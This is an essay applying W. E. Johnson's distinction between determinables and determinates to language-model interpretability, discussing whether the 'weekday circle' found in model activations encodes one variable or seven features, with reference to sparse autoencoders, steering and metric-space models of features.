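# Determinables and determinates as a model for neural network features

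## Determinables, determinates and the features of a neural network

A determinable is a general property that a thing can have only in some specific way. Colour is a determinable, because whatever has a colour is red or some other particular colour. The specific ways of having a determinable are its determinates. Scarlet is a determinate of colour, as 2 kg is of mass and Monday is of day of the week. Philosophers have used the two terms since 1921, mostly in debates about properties, laws of nature and mental causation.

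We can use the same relation to pose a question about language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text. A language model turns each word it processes into a long list of numbers. When researchers plotted the lists for the seven day names in a suitable plane, the days fell roughly on a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The network may have learned one variable, the day of the week, which takes seven values. It may instead have learned seven properties (being Monday, being Tuesday and so on) whose representations happen to form a ring, or it may have learned both. We can't tell from the plot alone, because any of these could produce it.

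Philosophers have worked out in some detail how a single property with many values differs from a collection of separate properties. They did this for colours and shapes, and the studies of the weekday circle do not use their terms. The weekday examples that accompany the colours therefore extend the philosophy. In these examples, "weekday" means any of the seven days of the week.

### Johnson's account

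The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced the terms "determinable" and "determinate" in *Logic, Part I* (1921) by comparing the sentences "Red is a colour" and "Plato is a man", which both seem to put an item into a class. Plato belongs with other men because they share the property of being human, but Johnson denied that red, green and yellow share any further property that makes them colours. He held that they are united by "the special kind of difference which distinguishes one colour from another". This difference makes red and blue incompatible, whereas red and circular are merely distinct. The logician A. N. Prior replied in 1949 that determinates do have something in common, since redness and blueness both characterise a thing in respect of its colour.

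Johnson also held that red is not colour plus something else. A square is a polygon that is also four-sided, equilateral and equiangular, so we can get from the general term to the specific one by adding conditions. No list of conditions gets us from "coloured" to "red" unless it includes redness itself. A description can therefore become more specific either by adding an adjective, as when "coloured ball" becomes "coloured rubber ball", or by making an existing one more specific, as when "coloured ball" becomes "red ball". Johnson's own example of a determinate of shape, circular, does not fit this contrast neatly, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* points out, a circle does have an ordinary conjunctive definition.

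In the same chapter, Johnson described plants under five determinables, including the number of seed leaves and the form of the corolla (the petals). A broad group leaves all five unspecified, while a narrow one fixes them. But some plants have no corolla, so the determinable for its form does not apply to them. Day of the week likewise applies to dates but not to objects such as teapots. Most words that a language model processes don't name a day, so an account that treats day of the week as a determinable inside the model has to explain when it applies as well as which value it takes.

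Determinates of one determinable exclude one another. If a surface is red, it is not blue. People usually add "at the same time and in the same place", but Johnson preferred to build the qualification into the thing described, since a surface with a red half and a blue half has two parts, each with its own colour. Days of the week must likewise be assigned to a particular place, because it can be Monday in Los Angeles and Tuesday in Tokyo at the same moment, but no one place has both days at once.

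Many determinates can also be compared. Red differs more from yellow than from orange, and such comparisons order the colours, with orange between red and yellow. Johnson distinguished discrete series, in which each member has a next one, as 4 follows 3, from continuous series, in which there is always another member between any two. Either kind can be cyclic, meaning that it comes back to where it began. Temperature and the hues on a colour wheel are both continuous, but only the hues are cyclic. The days of the week form a discrete cyclic series, since Monday follows Sunday. The exact time of the week is a different determinable, which is continuous and cyclic, but both could be drawn on the same circle.

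On Johnson's account, a single determinable does not need a continuum of values. If a network had seven separate states for the days of the week and nothing in between, that alone would not show that it had learned seven unrelated properties.

Comparing differences is not enough to define "between". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quality Order* notes, red differs more from yellow than from purplish red, but purplish red is not between red and yellow. Similarly, Monday is further from Wednesday than from Sunday, but Sunday is not between Monday and Wednesday. A stricter test is that B lies between A and C if the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C equals the distance from A to C. Counting in days by the shortest route, Tuesday passes this test for Monday and Wednesday (1 + 1 = 2) and Sunday fails it (1 + 3 = 4, but the direct distance is 2). If the days are drawn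 on a circle, the result also depends on whether distance is measured along the arc or straight across, since the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday falls inside the circle.

A determinable can have more than one dimension. Colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, but Johnson argued that these cannot occur apart from one another and that colour is therefore "single, though complex". (Black-and-white photographs are an awkward case because they have brightness without hue.) So counting coordinates is a poor way to count properties. Plotting a point on a circle takes two coordinates, but the circle may represent one property or several.

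Johnson ended the chapter with a postulate that things we can describe only loosely are in fact absolutely determinate. Even if we know only that a collection has more than seven members, it has an exact number of them. The exact number also determines more about the collection than "more than seven" does. The twelve apostles and the nine muses both number more than seven, but only twelve is divisible by four, whereas any two collections of twelve agree in every numerical respect. Likewise, two weekend dates can be followed by different days of the week, but every Saturday is followed by a Sunday.

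### The principles that philosophers list

Later writers turned these remarks into a list of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* lists fourteen, of which six are most directly relevant to the weekday circle.

| Principle | Colour | Day of the week |
|---|---|---|
| **Requisite determination:** whatever has a determinable has some determinate of it at every level of specificity | A coloured thing is red, or blue, or some other colour; a red thing is scarlet, or crimson, or some other red | A date falls on Monday, or Tuesday, or one of the other five days |
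| **Determinate incompatibility:** one thing cannot have two determinates of the same determinable at the same level at once | Nothing is red all over and blue all over at one time | No date is both a Monday and a Tuesday |
| **Determinable inheritance:** whatever has a determinate also has every determinable above it | A scarlet thing is red, and it is coloured | A Saturday is a weekend day, and it is a day of the week |
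| **Comparability:** determinates of one determinable are more or less alike in that respect | Red is more like orange than like blue | Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday |
| **Non-conjunctive specification:** a determinate is not its determinable plus an independent property | Red is not colour plus a further ingredient | Monday is not "some day of the week" plus a further ingredient |
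| **Non-disjunctive specification:** a determinable is not an either-or list of independent properties | Colour is not "red or blue or ..." | Day of the week is not "Monday or Tuesday or ..." |

Some of the fourteen principles follow from others. Requisite determination and determinate incompatibility together entail that a thing has exactly one determinate at each level. Inheritance runs only from determinate to determinable, so a scarlet thing must be red, but a red thing may be burgundy rather than scarlet.

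The last row is the most contested, as the weekday case shows. Some philosophers hold that a determinable is just the disjunction of its determinates. Others object that the members of an ordinary disjunction can be quite unlike each other and can occur together. In John Searle's example, yellow is more specific than "yellow or angry" but is not a determinate of it. Determinates of colour are similar and mutually exclusive, and a disjunction alone explains neither fact. Unlike the shades of red, though, the days of the week can all be listed. If day of the week is nothing more than those seven alternatives, there is much less difference between learning one variable and learning seven properties.

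The list is based on a few favourite examples, especially colour, and several items on it have apparent exceptions. For example, nobody can easily say whether a pentagon is more like a square or a hexagon. Philosophers have also proposed exceptions to requisite determination, such as an imagined speckled hen with no definite number of spots.

Tastes and sounds pose a problem for incompatibility, since a sauce can be sweet and sour, and two pitches can sound together in a chord. A trained listener can pick out the notes of a chord, which is not itself a pitch halfway between them. But red and yellow paint mix into an intermediate orange, in which neither colour can be seen separately. A network state that contained something of Monday and something of Tuesday could in principle resemble either the chord or the paint, but it would be a value between the two days only if it resembled the paint.

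The encyclopedia also lists the claim that determinables and determinates do not compete as causes. If a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet patch, the patch's being red and its being scarlet can both cause the peck. By the same reasoning, even if an experiment shows that a network's representation of Monday affects its output, a more general day-of-the-week variable may also affect it.

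Requisite determination is conditional and has positive alternatives: if a thing is coloured, then it is red or blue or green or some other colour. It therefore lets us infer that a coloured thing that is not red has some other colour, which logic alone does not. The principle is easy to confuse with the law of excluded middle, partly because Johnson modelled principles about determinables on the laws of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation of excluded middle, every proposition of the form "P or not P" is valid. "It is red or it is not red" is therefore true of anything, including the number seven, which is not red because it has no colour.

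This difference is substantial for the weekdays. Suppose a network has seven independent detectors, one for each day. Each is either active or inactive, so each satisfies the law of excluded middle. But nothing in this arrangement ensures that at least one detector is active when the text concerns a day, or that no two are active together. If the seven do behave like the determinates of one determinable, something about the network or its training has to account for it.

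### Activations, features and steering

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for each token. This list is called the activation, and one can treat it as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with that many dimensions. Most of the activations that matter here come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Activations hold a lot of information, but as raw numbers they are "opaque to a human reader", as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) put it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

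Interpretability researchers try to break activations down into meaningful parts, which they call features, but they have never agreed on what a feature is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers several definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so does an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car", which seems wrong. If only properties that people can understand count, the definition excludes features that nobody understands yet. A third definition counts the properties for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron (a single computing unit). Researchers still use the term in several ways, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes features as neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit that produces some behaviour.

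Part of the trouble is an ambiguity, familiar to philosophers of mind, between a representation's vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports an argument that talk of features shifts between the two. The weekday puzzle makes them easy to confuse. Monday excludes Tuesday in the calendar, which is a fact about content, but only experiments can establish whether the activation for Monday excludes the activation for Tuesday, which is a question about vehicles. The table of principles describes the days themselves, and a network could represent them correctly with vehicles that obey none of those principles, much as the word "red" need not be printed in red ink.

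The most common working assumption has been that features are directions. An activation *x* is then a sum,

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + *f*₃*v*₃ + ...

where each *v* is a fixed direction and each *f* is a number that measures how strongly that feature is active. On a given token most of the *f*s are zero. The directions can far outnumber the dimensions of the space if they are nearly, though not exactly, at right angles, an arrangement that researchers call superposition.

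This picture combines two claims that Chris Olah distinguished in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single arrow. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its arrow gets longer. Olah regarded linearity as the more fundamental claim, and it allows features to have several dimensions. In such a feature, the arrow's angle could represent the meaning and its length the intensity.

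To find directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder *E* turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths, *a* = ReLU(*Ex*), where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. A decoder *D* then tries to rebuild the activation as *Da*, and the columns of *D* are the dictionary entries. Training minimises

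‖*x* − *Da*‖² + λ × (the number of non-zero entries in *a*),

or a smoother version of it. The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the other term penalises the use of many entries at once, with λ fixing the balance between them. Dictionaries can be very large; Anthropic had trained one with 13 million entries by mid-2024. Because each entry is a single direction, the tool has no way of returning a circle as one item. It has to cover the circle with several directions, whatever the network itself does.

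Work from late 2026 has reopened the question of whether networks need this treatment. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first untangling them. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that steering a model's behaviour through its neurons works about as well as using trained methods.

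Steering means changing an activation while the model runs and observing what the model then does. A researcher might add a multiple of some direction, or replace the part of the activation that represents Monday with the part that represents Thursday, and check whether the predicted next word changes accordingly. This tests whether the model uses the information in an activation, since information can be present there without affecting the model's behaviour.

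*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features by strength. The weakest grade requires only that an activation carry some statistical information about a property. Stronger grades require that a decoder recover the property accurately, that researchers identify the directions the network itself uses, or that an intervention change behaviour through the proposed pathway. Accurate decoding does not guarantee identification, because a researcher could decode the day of the week from an activation without error and still not know whether the network stores it as one feature or as seven.

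### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the circle in two models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result along the directions in which it varied most. For one group, the plot showed the days of the week in a ring, clustered at the corners of a heptagon. The ring appeared along the second and third of these directions, while the first tracked intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone than to a flat circle.

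Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used a more direct construction in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They ran a model on twenty sentence templates, such as "On {day}, she missed her train", and averaged the activations for each day of the week. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven resulting points in calendar order. In one of their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, where even spacing would give 51.4. The rest of the curve comes from the fitting procedure and may or may not correspond to anything the network computes.

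If seven arrows of length 1, all at right angles to one another, represented the days of the week, every pair of days would be 1.41 apart. On a regular heptagon of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are at a distance of 1.56, and days three steps apart are at 1.95. The ring therefore has the graded differences that Johnson found among colours, which arrows at right angles would lack. But separate features need not lie at right angles, so the spacing is also compatible with seven features that overlap in an orderly way.

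Olah's 2024 note suggests that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous representation, and a reason to treat the circle as a single multidimensional feature. Gupta and colleagues have since argued that the circle behaves more like seven discrete states. Their finding removes one reason for believing in a single feature by Olah's criterion, but not by Johnson's, because seven discrete states in a cyclic series are still determinates under one determinable.

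## How a feature can be modelled as a determinable

Johnson described determinables in words, but activations are lists of numbers, so to compare them we need a definition of a determinable in terms of points, distances and functions. Two philosophers have given one for properties in general. Three mathematicians later proposed a very similar one for the features of language models, without citing either philosopher.

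### Spaces of possible values

In 2006 the philosopher Eric Funkhouser began from the ways in which determinates of one determinable can differ. Two colours can differ in hue, saturation or brightness, and Funkhouser called these the determination dimensions of colour. If we use them as axes, each point in the resulting space is one exact shade, a region of it is a less specific colour such as red, and the whole space is colour itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the model, a property B is a determinate of a property A if and only if it meets three conditions:

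1. A and B have the same determination dimensions.
2. B has every feature that A requires without variation. Every triangle has three sides, for example, so every determinate of triangularity must have three sides too.
3. The space of B is a proper subset of the space of A, so B covers some of A's points but not all of them.

Scarlet meets these conditions relative to red, and red meets them relative to colour. "Red and round" fails the first condition because it adds the dimensions of shape. Day of the week would have one dimension with seven positions. Monday is one position, and "weekend day" is the region containing Saturday and Sunday.

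But the third condition is too permissive. Monday and Thursday together are a proper subset of the week, yet being a Monday or a Thursday doesn't seem to be a specific way of being a day of the week. We could exclude such cases by adding a restriction, for example that a region must have no gaps.

In *Determinable nominalism* (2001), Denby took a determinable together with all its determinates as the basic unit of a theory of properties. This model uses a metric space, which is a set of points with a distance between every two of them. The distance is zero only from a point to itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point never makes it shorter. A determinable is a pair ⟨*S*, *f*⟩, where *S* is a metric space and *f* is a function that assigns things to points of *S*. For day of the week, *S* has seven points, the distance between two points is the fewest days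 from one to the other, counting forwards or backwards, and *f* assigns 7 December 2026 to the point for Monday. Each determinate corresponds to one point, together with the things that *f* assigns to that point.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates*, a thing falls under Denby's determinable if the function *f* assigns it to any point, and it instantiates a determinate if *f* assigns it to that determinate's point. A teapot gets no point, so day of the week does not apply to it. The same rule covers Johnson's plants without a corolla. But Denby's determinates are single points, so "weekend day" is not one of them. We could make it a value of a second, coarser determinable with the values "weekend" and "working week", but we would then have to explain how the two determinables are related, which Funkhouser's regions already do.

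Denby's definition is also very broad, because *S* can be any metric space and *f* any function. Suppose we label every date up to the end of 2030 with its day of the week, and every later date with the following day. Each date still gets exactly one of seven labels, and the labels still form a cycle, so this scheme is a determinable too. Denby meant the definition to cover such cases. Philosophers call such properties abundant and contrast them with sparse properties, which are far fewer and correspond to real similarities between things. Meinertsen, in *Mellor's Question*, deals only with sparse determinables for this reason. *Toy Models of Superposition* raises the same problem for the proposal that any function of a network's input is a feature. A network's fit to Denby's definition therefore means little unless we specify the space and the function first.

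### Presence and value

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from a formula for how a model represents an input *x*:

Ψ(*x*) = ρ₁(*x*)*v*₁(*x*) + ρ₂(*x*)*v*₂(*x*) + ρ₃(*x*)*v*₃(*x*) + ...

Ψ(*x*) is the representation, here an activation, and the formula has one term for each feature present in the input. The number ρ is the feature's presence, which is never negative and is zero when the feature is absent. Each *v* is a vector of length 1 in a subspace belonging to that feature. If every *v* is fixed, the formula reduces to the model of features as directions, and only the presences can change between inputs. In the new formula, *v* can also turn within its subspace, so it can encode a value.

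Neuroscientists have a similar reason to separate a feature's presence from its value. Activity in one brain region may indicate that a face is present, which is a yes-or-no matter. But some features, such as the orientation of a line or the category of an object, have many possible values. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) argues that for these features it makes no sense to ask whether one target category is present or absent. Modell and colleagues include both presence and value in their model. If colour is present in an input, it has a presence above zero and a value, which might specify the exact hue, saturation and lightness.

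In this model, the feature itself is a metric space whose points are its possible values. This makes the model very similar to Denby's.

| | Funkhouser | Denby | Modell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General property** | A space of determination dimensions | A metric space and a function into it | A metric space |
| **Specific property** | A region or point of the space | A point, with the things assigned to it | A point, called a value |
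| **When the general property applies** | When a thing has a position in the space | When the function assigns the thing a point | When presence is above zero |
| **Similarity** | Distance in the space | Distance in the space | Distance in the space |
| **Link to activations** | None | None | Each value has its own direction |

Denby's function, however, either assigns a thing a point or does not, whereas a feature can be present to a degree. Denby also counts the function as part of the determinable, while Modell and colleagues leave it out of the feature's definition and use a label to tell features apart. For example, the day of the week that a text mentions and the day of the week it was written are identical as metric spaces, since both have seven values in a cycle. They differ only in the function from texts to values.

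The last row of the table covers the part of the model that concerns networks, which Modell and colleagues call the continuous correspondence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each value of a feature has its own direction in activation space, different values have different directions, and a small change in value makes a small change in direction. If the space of values is also closed and bounded, the directions have the same overall shape as the values. For example, the directions form a curve when the values form a line, and a loop when the values form a circle.

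A second hypothesis is that, for values close together, the cosine of the angle between their arrows depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. Modell and colleagues prove from the two hypotheses that the length of any path through the values is proportional to the length of the matching path through the directions. For two arrows of length 1, the squared straight-line distance between their tips is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. If cos θ = *g*(*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the values, then for very small *d* the squared distance between the tips is about −2*g*′(0)*d*². Every tiny step is therefore scaled by the same factor, √(−2*g*′(0)), and so is the whole path. We could then recover the distances between values by measuring along the curve.

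Modell and colleagues also suggest why it would bend. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its input, and an arrangement that occupies more dimensions lets such sums compute more functions of the value. For example, if the days of the week lie on a flat ring, a straight cut can separate the weekend from the other five days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. The second separation becomes possible if some of the points rise out of the plane. When they plotted Mistral 7B's activations for the days of the week in three dimensions, the ring wove up and down in the third.

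A feature need not be continuous. The definition explicitly covers features with a single value, a discrete set of values or a continuum of values. The seven days of the week, with distances counted in days, form a metric space. In the hypothesis, "continuous" describes the correspondence, and any correspondence is continuous if the values are seven separate points. The hypothesis then requires only that the seven days have different directions, and it would hold even if those directions were all at right angles. The theorem about paths is also vacuous here, because no continuous path leads from one isolated point to another.

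A feature with a single value, such as "floppy ears", is a metric space with one point. It counts as a feature under this definition, but it is not a determinable in the philosophers' sense because they require a determinable to have more than one determinate. So the determinable model can describe at most some of a network's features.

### A sentence containing "Monday"

Suppose a network is processing the last word of the sentence "The library is closed on Monday". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the seven days are evenly spaced on a flat circle of radius 1, with Sunday at 0 degrees. Monday's arrow then points at 51.4 degrees and has the coordinates (0.62, 0.78). If the weekday feature has a presence of 3, it contributes (1.87, 2.35) to the activation at that word. Other features, perhaps for capital letters and opening hours, contribute arrows in their own subspaces.

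We can vary presence and value separately. If we change the value to Thursday and leave the presence at 3, the contribution becomes (−2.70, −1.30). If we keep Monday and double the presence, the contribution becomes (3.74, 4.69), which is twice as long and points the same way.

We can also describe the same activation with seven single-valued features. The Monday feature has a fixed arrow at (0.62, 0.78) and a presence of 3, and the other six have a presence of zero. The total is again (1.87, 2.35). The first description encodes the day in the value of one feature, and the second encodes it in which of seven features is present. When a sentence involves only one day, both descriptions give the same activation, so we cannot tell from the activation which is right.

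They can give different activations when a sentence mentions two days. In "The library is closed on Monday and Tuesday", the Monday and Tuesday features might each have a presence of 2 at the end of the sentence. Their arrows would add up to an arrow of length 3.60 at 77.1 degrees, midway between the two days. A weekday feature with only seven values could not produce this arrow. A weekday feature whose values filled the whole circle could, but it would represent a single value between Monday and Tuesday, as orange lies between red and yellow. It takes experiments to find out which of these, if any, real networks do.

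### What the models assume

Denby's model and the model by Modell and colleagues both assign values with a function, which gives each thing in its domain exactly one value. So by definition, anything with the general property has exactly one of its most specific values. The encyclopedia's notes explain that, in Denby's model, a thing can't have two determinates because *f* is a function. Funkhouser's model requires the same assumption, since two regions that don't overlap exclude each other only if each thing occupies a single point.

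So the formalism doesn't imply that a network represents one day at a time, and neither does the formula for Ψ(*x*), which allows the weekday arrow to point anywhere in the weekday subspace, including halfway between two days. The correspondence hypothesis confines the arrow to directions that belong to values, but this hypothesis is a claim about networks and could be false.

It could fail in two ways. Jessica Wilson, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, distinguishes "glutty" cases of indeterminacy, in which a thing has too many candidate determinates, from "gappy" cases, in which it has too few. Her example of a glut is an iridescent feather that is red from one angle and blue from another, so neither is *the* colour of the feather. A network might be in a glutty state after "Monday and Tuesday" and in a gappy one after "one day that week".

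Even a counterexample would not force us to give up the formalism. Suppose an activation did represent both Monday and Tuesday. We could replace the seven days with the 127 non-empty sets of days, and the activation would again have exactly one value, {Monday, Tuesday}. We can make almost any data fit if we choose the space of values after seeing the data, so unique determination is a real prediction only if we commit to the seven-value space beforehand.

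Distances can be adjusted in the same way. Modell and colleagues tested their theory on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances along the curve did not match the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart. They then measured each year's position as the logarithm of how long it fell before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and found a correlation of 0.99. GPT-2 may represent time this way, and it could plausibly have learned from text to space recent years further apart. But they chose the second measure because the first had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

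For the dates of the year, they tested text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces for whole passages. Distances around a circle of dates fitted the embeddings well, with a correlation of 0.97. They proposed a continuous circle as the space of values, but their inputs were whole dates such as "1st January", so a few hundred closely spaced points would have fitted equally well. The evidence that distances matched was weaker for colours.

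### What has the property

In Modell and colleagues' model, the input "takes" a value. The input is a piece of text, though, and even the word "Monday" is not a Monday in the way that 7 December 2026 is. Neither is an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The bearer of the property could be the day itself, the content that the network represents, or the activation.

Philosophers have a related dispute about ordinary determinables. Some hold that mass is a property of properties such as 2 kg, which is a mass, while others hold that it is a property of the objects that weigh something. Meinertsen defends the second view, partly because it accounts better for intermediate cases such as red, which comes between colour and scarlet. If Meinertsen is right, we can't call day of the week a determinable in a network without saying which particular thing has it.

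If the bearer is the day itself, all the principles in the earlier table hold, but they would hold even if the network had learned nothing about days.

If the bearer is the activation, determinacy is guaranteed, because every activation has an exact number in each coordinate, up to the precision of the computer. It therefore has an exact position in the weekday plane and, unless that position is the centre, exactly one angle. This applies to the activation for "teapot" as well as the activation for "Monday". We can't infer how definite an activation's content is from the fact that the activation itself is definite.

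Mandik (2010), in *indeterminate determinables in reality*, contrasts a car's colour with our beliefs about it. We can believe that a parked car has been painted some colour without believing of any particular colour that the car is that colour. Mandik takes it that most people accept that we can have such beliefs, though hardly anyone thinks a car could be coloured without having a particular colour. It is more controversial whether we could *see* something as green without seeing it as some shade of green. Mandik is inclined to think we could, against George Berkeley's argument that we can't picture a coloured thing without picturing an exact colour. The brain of someone who has the belief about the car is still in some exact physical state. In the same way, an activation with exact coordinates might represent that something happened on a day of the week without representing which day.

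Funkhouser's later work gives another reason not to treat an activation as a more specific version of its content. A review of his 2014 book *The Logical Structure of Kinds* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the argument with pain. Pains differ in intensity, which is a determination dimension of pain. The nerve activity that underlies a pain varies along different dimensions, so it *realises* the pain and is not a specific way of being in pain. Activations for "Monday" likewise differ from sentence to sentence in thousands of coordinates, but they don't thereby represent different kinds of Monday. For example, they differ in presence, although no date is more of a Monday than another.

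The reviewer doubts that the line is so clear, because Funkhouser leaves it to scientists to decide what the dimensions of a property are, and scientists studying pain might include its mechanisms. Interpretability researchers could similarly classify features by mechanism, but they would then be describing kinds of vehicle and would still need to find out what each one represents.

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, describes how two influential papers use "feature" ambiguously, for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. It recommends asking separately what a model represents and which part of the model represents it. The weekday circle is an arrangement of vehicles, so it bears most directly on the second question.

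*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that some features represent properties of the output a network is about to produce, rather than properties of the input. After "The day after Monday is", an activation could represent Monday as the day mentioned and Tuesday as the next word. That would not break the rule that determinates exclude one another, any more than wearing a red shirt with blue trousers does. But a decoder trained to find "the day" in such an activation might recover the day mentioned, even though the model's next step depends on the day to be predicted.

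The most useful candidate for a determinable in a network is therefore a property that involves the activation's content, namely *representing a day of the week*. Its determinates would be representing Monday, representing Tuesday and so on. This property differs from having certain coordinates, and it need not obey the principles that dates obey. Every date that falls on a day of the week falls on a particular one, but the belief about the car suggests that a state could represent a day without representing a particular one. If that happens in networks, requisite determination fails for representing a day of the week, although it still holds for dates.

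### Earlier uses of determinables for thought

Uriah Kriegel used determinables to defend adverbialism, the view that thinking of something is thinking in a certain way and does not involve a relation to the thing thought of. On this view, thinking of Monday could be a specific way of thinking of a day. *The Determinable-Determinate Relation Can't Save Adverbialism* argues that Kriegel's defence fails. The dispute concerns human thought, and no well-known work seems to apply the relation to neural network features, although a more obscure one may exist.

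*Empiricism without Magic*, by Buckner, may be the closest philosophical work on networks. It takes up a puzzle from John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle must be "neither equilateral, equicrural [isosceles], nor scalenon; but all and none of these at once". Berkeley ridiculed the idea of a triangle with inconsistent properties. In the terms used here, triangularity is a determinable, and Locke was asking how a mind could represent it without representing one of its determinates. Buckner treats this as a puzzle about abstraction and argues that image-recognition networks show how to solve it. Layer by layer, they turn pictures of particular things into representations that are less affected by irrelevant variation. The weekday circle is a different case, because the network has kept the differences between the days.

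*Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) comes closer to Denby's mathematics. It identifies a property with the set of inputs that have it, and counts a pattern in the activations as denoting the property if a separately trained model can use it to pick out those inputs well enough. Under this definition, being a Monday and being a Tuesday are two sets that researchers test separately. Denby's single function and metric add mutual exclusion and an order, which this definition doesn't provide.

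In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) also applies metaphysics to neural networks, but uses it to develop a scheme for classifying what researchers implicitly assume to exist when they write about representations.

### Whether the metaphysics is idle

A sceptic could object that the philosophy is unnecessary once we have the mathematics. Modell and colleagues described presence, value and distance without using the word "determinable", and the same conclusions follow from their definitions whether or not we call the values determinates.

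The objection seems right about one large part of the philosophy, the dispute over what determinables are, including whether they are just disjunctions of their determinates. Denby constructs determinables out of sets. Guo, in a doctoral thesis at Durham University, prefers to speak of dimensions, which are respects in which objects can be some way and are not themselves properties. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one can accept the structure of Funkhouser's or Denby's model without sharing its author's view of what determinables are. The rival views could therefore all be compatible with the same metric space and function, and no experiment on a network would favour one over another.

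The objection is weaker against the principles. We can't infer from a metric space of seven days whether a network that represents Saturday also represents the weekend. Determinable inheritance suggests that it might, although the principle concerns days and may not apply to representations of them. We also can't infer from the metric space that a general weekday variable and a representation of Monday can both affect the output, as the principle about causes suggests. Someone could think of both points without reading Johnson, but they don't follow from defining a feature as a metric space.

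## The case that the weekday circle encodes one variable

Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circle, also made the main argument that it encodes a single variable. In their view, the days of the week form one two-dimensional feature that does not break down into simpler ones, and some models use this feature to calculate. Although they did not describe it as a determinable, the two ideas are close because their feature would be a single quantity, the angle on a circle, with the days as its values.

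### When a feature is more than a sum of simpler ones

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that turns some inputs into lists of numbers, all of the same length. The feature is active only on those inputs, and the length of the list is its number of dimensions.

This definition alone makes multidimensional features too easy to find. If one number measures how French a text is and another measures how angry it is, we can write them as a pair and call the pair a two-dimensional feature. To exclude such cases, Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that its coordinates divide into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of two conditions:

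- **Separability:** *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Knowing *a* tells us nothing about *b*. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- **Mixture:** *p*(*a*, *b*) = *w* *p*(*a*)δ(*b*) + (1 − *w*) *q*(*a*, *b*). In a share *w* of cases, *b* is exactly zero and only *a* varies. The remaining cases follow another distribution, *q*, that does not overlap with the first. Their example is a "one-hot" code for breeds of dog, in which each breed has its own axis and only one axis is in use at a time.

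A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition.

Real activations are too noisy to meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a score. The separability index is the least information that *a* gives about *b* across all rotations. Suppose the seven days are equally common and lie at the corners of a regular heptagon. Even at the least informative rotation, one coordinate narrows the day down to at most two candidates, and the index is 1.95 bits. Specifying a day completely takes 2.81 bits, so the heptagon is far from separable.

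The mixture index is the largest share of cases that fit inside a thin, flat band:

*M*(*f*) = max P( |*v*·*f* + *c*| < ε√E[(*v*·*f* + *c*)²] )

Here *v* sets the direction the band faces, *c* sets its position, and ε sets its width relative to the typical distance of the points from its centre line. A high score means the feature often varies little in some direction, as a mixture would.

Making the band very narrow shows what this index measures. In a one-hot code for the days, Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Every day except Sunday has a zero in the last place, so a single hyperplane (the equivalent of a flat plane in more dimensions) contains six of the seven days. If the days are the corners of a heptagon instead, a straight line can pass through only two of them. If points are spread evenly around a whole circle, a line still crosses it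 in at most two places, which contain a negligible share of the points.

| Arrangement | Share in a very narrow band | Share when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days on seven separate axes | 6/7, or 86% | 86% |
| Seven days at the corners of a heptagon | 2/7, or 29% | 29% |
| Points spread evenly around a circle | 0% | 22% |

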